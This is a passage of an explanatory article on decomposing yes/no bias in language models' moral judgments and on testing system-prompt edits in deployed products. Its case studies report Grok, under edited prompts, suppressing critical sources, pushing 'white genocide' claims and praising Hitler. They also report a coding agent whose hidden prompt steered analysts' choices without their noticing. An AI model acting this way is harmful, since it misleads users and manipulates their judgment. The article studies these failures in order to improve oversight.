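Mistral's results fit a model that usually picks by position, since its choice rarely changed when only the labels moved but usually changed when the scenarios switched places. Sampling noise accounts for part of every figure, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6. The near-complete reversal of moral preferences that Lin cites occurred in Llama 2 7B, the oldest model here.

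### Building a crossed design

Suppose a model says Yes to "Do you approve of the ban?" 30% of the time and No to "Do you oppose the ban?" 50% of the time. Both replies favour the ban. The simplest calculation treats each figure as the model's stance, meaning its side of the question without the effects of form, plus or minus a lean towards the word "Yes":

stance + lean = 30%

stance − lean = 50%

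Solving these gives a stance of 40% in favour and a lean of −10 points, which is a 10-point lean towards "No". But both questions listed "Yes" first, so the lean could come from the word or from its position. The researcher therefore repeats them with the options reversed (the figures are invented):

| Options as printed | Yes to "approve" | No to "oppose" | Stance | Lean towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
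| Yes or No | 30% | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| No or Yes | 38% | 42% | 40% | −2 |

The effect of the word is the average of the two leans, −6 points. The effect of position is half the difference between them, −4 points, so the model leans towards whichever option comes last. This crossed design, which pairs every version of one feature with every version of the other, needs no extra replies, because the standard error of the stance with 200 replies is about 3.5 points whether the researcher sends one version 200 times or each of the four 50 times.

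The word "Yes" is still both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, the researcher can use letters, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no", and reverse their meanings in half the versions. Combining the two letter assignments with the two verbs, "approve" and "oppose", and the two printed orders gives eight versions. A consistent respondent gives an affirmative verdict in exactly half of them, because it says yes to one verb and no to the other. A model that gives affirmative verdicts in more than half has what Haonan Huang of Princeton University calls verdict attachment.

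### What the crossed design found in ten models

Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (November 2026 version) applies this design to twenty dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, one of them adapted. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered them in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the request called for. Nearly all of the 1.35 million requests were made in July and August 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas because some models refused the two about a vet. The number of requests makes the figures for those 18 precise, but they are still a small sample of moral questions.

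Huang reports each effect on a scale from −1 to +1, where the 10-point lean in the example would be −0.20. The table's combined effect is for questions that list "Yes" first and equals the word effect plus the position effect, apart from rounding.

| Model and reasoning | Combined effect | Word "Yes" | First position | Verdict attachment, letters A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
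| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, none | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A combined effect of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "Yes" to only about 5% of the questions, counting "approve" and "oppose" equally. With letters the lean disappeared, so it was a lean away from the word rather than from agreeing. (Many of Sonnet 4.5's replies were in an unreadable form, and only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no questions were complete.)

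GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. It would have passed a test that only compared "approve" with "oppose", but when letters labelled the answers, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time instead of 50%. Using numbers or plus and minus signs as labels gave similar results.

Huang treats this as a bias that yes/no questions hide. However, every "Yes" is also an affirmative verdict, so the word effect should include any verdict attachment. Luna's word effect could be −0.03 only if a strong bias against the word "Yes" cancelled the attachment almost exactly. The other labels give no sign of such a bias, and Luna leaned towards "I do" over "I do not" by 0.29. It seems more likely that matching codes to answers changes how Luna responds than that plain yes/no questions hide a constant preference.

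Huang concludes that every configuration has at least one bias. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, this holds for 20 of the 23. The other three are the two Gemini configurations and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, and their largest effects are below 0.06.

Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. It cut Sonnet 4.5's combined effect from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but left the word effect at about −0.16. Luna's combined effect barely changed with more reasoning, although its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee it. At low effort, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of requests.

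### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A small effect can mean that the form of the question hardly influences a model, or that the dilemmas were too clear-cut for the influence to show. To distinguish these, Huang needed a measure of stance that didn't use yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, in 24 versions with different scales and wordings. If a model rates one course 7 out of 10 and the other 4, its stance θ is +0.3. Huang then fitted the yes/no answers to

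P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where P is the probability of choosing the first course. Susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the stance. The sign is plus when the form favours that course and minus when it favours the other. Decisiveness depends on s, and a smaller s means a more abrupt switch from one answer to the other. With m = 0.2, the formula gives these probabilities for the two forms:

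| Stance θ | Less decisive model, s = 0.2 | More decisive model, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% and 27% | 98% and 2% |
| 0.4 | 95% and 73% | 100% and 98% |
| 0.8 | 99% and 95% | 100% and 100% |

The two models are equally susceptible to the question's form, but on a dilemma with a stance of 0.4, the form moves the decisive model by only 2 points and the other by 22. This is the same log-odds effect that appears in near-ties, but here the stance is measured separately.

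Three configurations had small combined effects, for different reasons according to the fit. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed no clear effect of word or position, which is fairly good evidence of low susceptibility to both. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, and the fit suggests its word and position effects were large but opposed each other. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its susceptibility remains uncertain.

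Huang also tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before reading the yes/no answers. The predicted average word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32, but reusing the old average would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The formula is therefore useful for describing a model's overall behaviour, but not for correcting its answer to a particular question.

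### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also collected free-text decisions, which two other models, one Claude and one GPT, classified. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a choice, so the judges never assigned the same reply to opposite sides.

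The agreement between judges is strong evidence that a second model can read such replies reliably, but it doesn't show that the replies express a stable view. One of the prompts began "You must decide", which makes a high rate of clear choices less informative. The free-text decisions ranked the dilemmas much as the acceptability ratings did, with a typical correlation of 0.87, which is better evidence of a stable view. The yes/no answers, once balanced, matched the ratings equally well. But correlation ignores a constant shift, so two methods could rank the dilemmas the same way while one favoured action more often in every dilemma.

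For a single question such as the car ban, free-text answers labelled by a separate classifier are probably the best complement to a crossed yes/no design. If the two methods give different majorities, the model's answer depends on the form of the question, which neither method would have revealed alone.

### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

The calculation assumes that anyone who doesn't approve of the ban opposes it. In the earlier example, the model answered "Yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "Yes" to "oppose" 50% of the time. Perhaps it was neutral in the remaining 20% and truthfully answered "No" to both questions. The supposed lean towards "No" would then be part of its opinion.

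Huang acknowledges that yes/no answers can't fully rule out neutrality as the reason a model answers "No" to both questions. The best evidence against it comes from changing the labels. A neutral model would answer both questions negatively whether it had to write "No" or "B", but Sonnet 4.5's strong lean disappeared with letters, so neutrality is a poor explanation for that model. A researcher who finds a lean towards "No" in another model should run the same check, or offer "Neither" as an option.

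The results also depend on how a researcher reverses the question. The main design changes one verb. In a further test of three models, Huang rewrote the whole question so that each version named a different course of action. For the car question, this would mean asking "Should the city ban private cars?" and "Should the city keep its centre open to private cars?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, while its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The word effects in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also grew. The abstract reports the +0.42 without the supplement's qualification that this figure applies only to the one-verb design. Nobody should therefore quote these figures as fixed traits of the model.

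Simple addition can fail too. Suppose the two figures are 2% and 60% instead of 30% and 50%. Their average is 31%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 15%. With 30% and 50%, both methods give about 40%. When the two forms produce such different answers, the estimate of the stance depends heavily on the formula, and reporting the percentage for each form is more honest.

### Whether there is a stance to find

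A balanced design produces a number even if the model has no view. A model that answers "Yes" to everything gets a stance of 50%, and so does one that answers at random. For example, the pretrained models' answers in the 2023 survey study barely depended on the question once the order was balanced. A stance is more than an artefact of averaging only if it differs between questions and those differences persist when the questions are asked in other ways.

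By that test, current models have stances on some dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings strongly favoured the sacrificial option in a dilemma set in Rwanda, with a stance of +0.99 compared with an average of −0.67 among the models. The result hardly varied between versions of the question, and the model chose the same option in free text. Huang argues that a model can't coordinate its answers across separate requests, so agreement between them must come from a stable disposition. That seems right, though the disposition could come from memorised discussions of a well-known dilemma rather than a general moral principle.

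On other dilemmas, the model may have no consistent judgement to recover. For Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning, the stance on 8 of the 18 dilemmas was smaller than its typical variation between versions of the rating question. On a dilemma about paying a ransom, the average stance was −0.01, with a variation of 0.16. Collecting more replies would make that average more precise, but the model would still favour paying in some versions and refusing in others. For such a question, the researcher should report the result for each version and not assign the model a side.

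## Changing the system prompt of a product in use

A company has to choose one system prompt for its product, whereas a researcher can report results for each wording. Companies often edit the prompt to fix a problem quickly, because an edit doesn't require retraining the model. The edit can reach every user within hours, usually without their knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, have each publicly explained why they had to add or remove particular lines.

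### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". (A tool call is a request to use another program, such as one to open a file.) The same line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

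According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed "a 3% drop" for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

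The 3% figure is weak evidence of how much damage this one line did. Anthropic attributes the harm to the line in combination with other changes to the prompt, and gives no starting score, number of runs or margin of error. It also doesn't specify whether the 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. From a hypothetical score of 70%, a fall of 3 points would leave 67%, and a proportional fall of 3% would leave 67.9%.

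The first tests missed the problem because they covered too few kinds of task. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, so the word limit may have hurt code quality by cutting useful working along with the padding. The limit also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7.

Two unrelated faults had already made users' complaints hard to interpret. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April. Both faults were fixed before the length limit went live, so they can't have hidden its effect in a test. But users had been reporting various symptoms for six weeks, so a new complaint on 17 April would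 have looked like another report of the earlier problems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not from the line Anthropic said it had removed, so they don't show that the line was still there.

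### OpenAI's ban on goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per reply as in the rest.

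The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. The rest came from training, where OpenAI had rewarded the model for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit may then have reinforced itself, because developers reuse some of a model's output as training examples.

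OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. It removed the reward and filtered the training data too late for that model, so it added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The line appears twice in the published prompt.

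OpenAI has not published a measurement of how well the ban worked. In Vasileva's tests, models usually obeyed bans of this kind. OpenAI did publish a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so anyone could give both versions the same tasks and count how often each one mentions the creatures.

The evidence on the Nerdy prompt is better. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, so retiring the prompt did not remove a tendency that training had already spread.

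### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok replies to public posts on the social network X, so many people can see the effects of a bad instruction. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users noticed it because xAI let them view the prompt. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had played no part in it (Fortune, 2025).

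On 14 May, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an employee changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck had already suspected a fixed instruction because Grok kept making nearly identical points.

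xAI promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from editing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to CNN. Less than eight weeks later, on the night of 7 July, a software update put obsolete instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and the instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI found the cause by removing instructions and running other experiments. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), identifies three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that Grok had matched the tone of extremist threads when it should have refused to reply.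 This is plausible given how readily models continue a pattern in a conversation, but xAI gave no figures.

News reports from before the statement attributed the behaviour to a different line of the system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) cited an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line during the incident but didn't list it among the causes. Without the results of xAI's experiments, outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

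xAI kept changing the published prompt. Neumann and colleagues found that on 12 July it added a sentence again allowing "politically incorrect" responses, with the same condition about evidence. Three days later, it added an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This addressed a different problem in the new Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025).

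### Experts who followed a hidden instruction

A system prompt can change what people decide even when the replies contain nothing false. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They estimated how much an advisory programme helped farms in an invented cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

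The work included four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt instructed it to make an honest case for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, versus the 50% expected by chance.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that when analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side.

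The agent also had an assigned lean on the final recommendation. This shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's leans on the four earlier choices may have had more influence. In an exploratory analysis, they correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

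The trial used one task with artificial data, in a field the analysts didn't know, so it may overstate how far people defer to an agent in their own field. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. It also describes a check in which the agent had no assigned lean and still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So deleting the hidden instruction would not have made the agent neutral, and the agent would probably have pushed every analyst in the same direction.

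Ordinary prompt tests would miss such an effect because neither option is wrong. A test can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong part of the output. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) added a belief about the expected result to the prompts of two coding agents. One agent's statistical estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions almost always supported the belief, so a company that compared only the estimates would have concluded that the added text had no effect.

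### How long prompts are and how much they change

The four incidents at Anthropic and xAI each involved a few lines, but whole prompts are often thousands of words long. Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies in June and July 2026. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words and those for coding agents averaged 3,878. Most of the collected prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so they may not match what the companies actually use.

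Some companies' prompts share a lot of text. About 54% of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a coding agent derived from the open-source project Cline, also appear in Cline's prompt. So do 50% of those in the prompt of Tencent's CodeBuddy. A copied instruction is worth testing again, since it may have suited a different model.

The most reliable figures on revision come from Anthropic's dated prompt archive. Across twelve releases of the prompt for its Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words each time. For Opus the average was 1,424. A replaced word counts twice, as one removal and one addition, but these are still large changes for prompts of about 3,000 words. When so much changes at once, comparing scores before and after a release can't show which edit changed them.

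Long prompts also go out of date. A leaked 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork product contained 922 dates, links, version numbers and similar references, many repeated. The researchers found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files, though these may apply to different situations rather than conflict. They recommend recording versions and running regression tests, which repeat the same tasks after each change to check that everything still works. They didn't test whether differences between prompts affected behaviour. Companies could test this, but Neumann and colleagues write that developers rarely report systematic tests of their own system prompts.

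### A procedure for changing a prompt

The following steps would have caught some of these faults earlier, or at least made them easier to trace.

1. Save every version of the prompt with its date, the reason for the edit and the model it is for. Anthropic now restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Include any text that other software adds, since obsolete instructions reached Grok through a code update.

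2. Run the old and new prompts on the same tasks during the same period, using the exact version of the product that customers will get. Anthropic's staff were often using a different version of Claude Code. Some tasks should have nothing to do with the purpose of the edit. A test of a length limit, for example, should check whether the code works as well as whether the replies are shorter.

3. Remove the new lines one at a time and repeat the tasks. Then remove related lines together, because one line can hide the effect of another. Deleting only one copy of the goblin ban from the Codex prompt might change nothing, since the other copy would remain.

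4. Release the new prompt to a small, randomly chosen share of users and keep the rest on the old one for comparison. Claude Code's features go to Anthropic employees first, according to Willison, but employees may use a product differently from customers.

5. Record the prompt version, model version, interface and backend identifier (such as OpenAI's system fingerprint) with every reply.

6. Repeat a fixed set of tasks regularly, even when nobody has edited the prompt. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley prompt changed within nine days under the same model version.

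The interface belongs in the record because it may affect the model's replies. A developer wrote in an online discussion that GPT-4o mini replied differently to the same prompt through two of OpenAI's interfaces. It always returned only a tag marking the request as rejected through the Responses API, but added detailed reasoning to the tag through the Chat Completions API. The developer said the difference did not occur with every prompt and gave no counts. Until someone measures the difference, the report is only a reason to test through the interface that the product uses.

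### How many runs a comparison needs

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If each version runs on its own random set of tasks, the number of runs needed per version is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real. The result is about 3,750 runs per version, or 7,500 in total. With only 500 runs per version, the test would detect the loss about 17% of the time, so a finding of "no regression" would mean little.

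Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number a great deal. Suppose the agent always completes 60% of the tasks and always fails 20%. On the remaining 20%, it succeeds half the time with the old prompt and 35% of the time with the new one. The overall rates are still 70% and 67%, but four-fifths of the tasks now add no noise to the comparison. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version completes, and c the share that only the new version completes. The number of tasks needed is then

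n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

In this example b is 6.5% and c is 3.5%, which gives about 860 tasks, each run once with each prompt.

| Change in success rate | Tasks | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | Different for each version | 350 |
| 70% to 67% | Different for each version | 3,750 |
| 70% to 67.9% | Different for each version | 7,600 |
| 70% to 67% | Same for both, as in the example | 860 |

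As the third row shows, the number of runs needed depends on whether Anthropic's 3% is a proportional fall or a fall of 3 percentage points. If the starting score was 70%, detecting the proportional fall would take about twice as many runs.

A company with fewer than 860 tasks can run each one several times, but the result may not apply to other tasks. When a company removes fifteen lines one at a time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54% if the comparisons are independent. Testing every line on a small set of tasks and then using new runs to retest the lines that appear to matter takes fewer runs than testing all fifteen at full size.

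A gradual release can provide more data than most test sets. If 5% of users get the new prompt and the rest keep the old one, about 2,000 sessions with the new prompt are enough to detect the same 3-point loss. This assumes that the company can tell which sessions succeeded and that the sessions are independent, which isn't quite true when one person starts several. Few products record success that clearly, so companies often depend on complaints, which take longer to interpret, as Anthropic found in March.

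### What a published prompt reveals

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users, and an overwhelming majority wanted more openness about system prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI had published Grok's prompts as of July 2025, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none for their leading systems. OpenAI has since published the Codex prompt.

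When a system prompt is published, readers can spot instructions whose wording is plainly objectionable. X users found the February 2025 line about Musk and Trump by reading the prompt, and xAI withdrew the line. Outsiders can also follow revisions to published prompts. Neumann and colleagues noticed, for example, that Anthropic's instructions on sexual or violent creative writing changed within months from permitting some of it to prohibiting graphic content.

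A published prompt may not be the one in use, however. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and could not find the line about offending people that xAI blamed for the July incident. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

A published prompt can also be incomplete. Five published Claude prompts have much longer leaked counterparts, and in four of the five pairs the leaked version contained most of the published text, so the published prompts seem to be authentic but partial. Someone who read only the published versions would get a poor idea of what most of the instructions are about. Patsakis and colleagues found that, on average, 34.5% of the words in the published versions concerned safety, compared with 8.9% in the leaked versions, and 17.1% concerned tools, compared with 57.2%.

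Even a complete prompt would not predict behaviour well. Reading the Nerdy prompt would not have revealed that GPT-5.5 would mention goblins without it. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that inspecting a company's system prompt could reveal the company's real priorities, but points out that developers can also train a preference into a model, where it is much harder to see. The agent in Anthropic's trial showed a strong preference even without a system prompt, making the same choices in 91% of runs.

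Anthropic had the full prompt, the model and several weeks for testing, and still didn't foresee what a 25-word limit would do. Outsiders who have only the prompt's text are less able to predict such effects. They would learn more if companies published the complete prompt for each release, including the tool instructions, and its regression test results.
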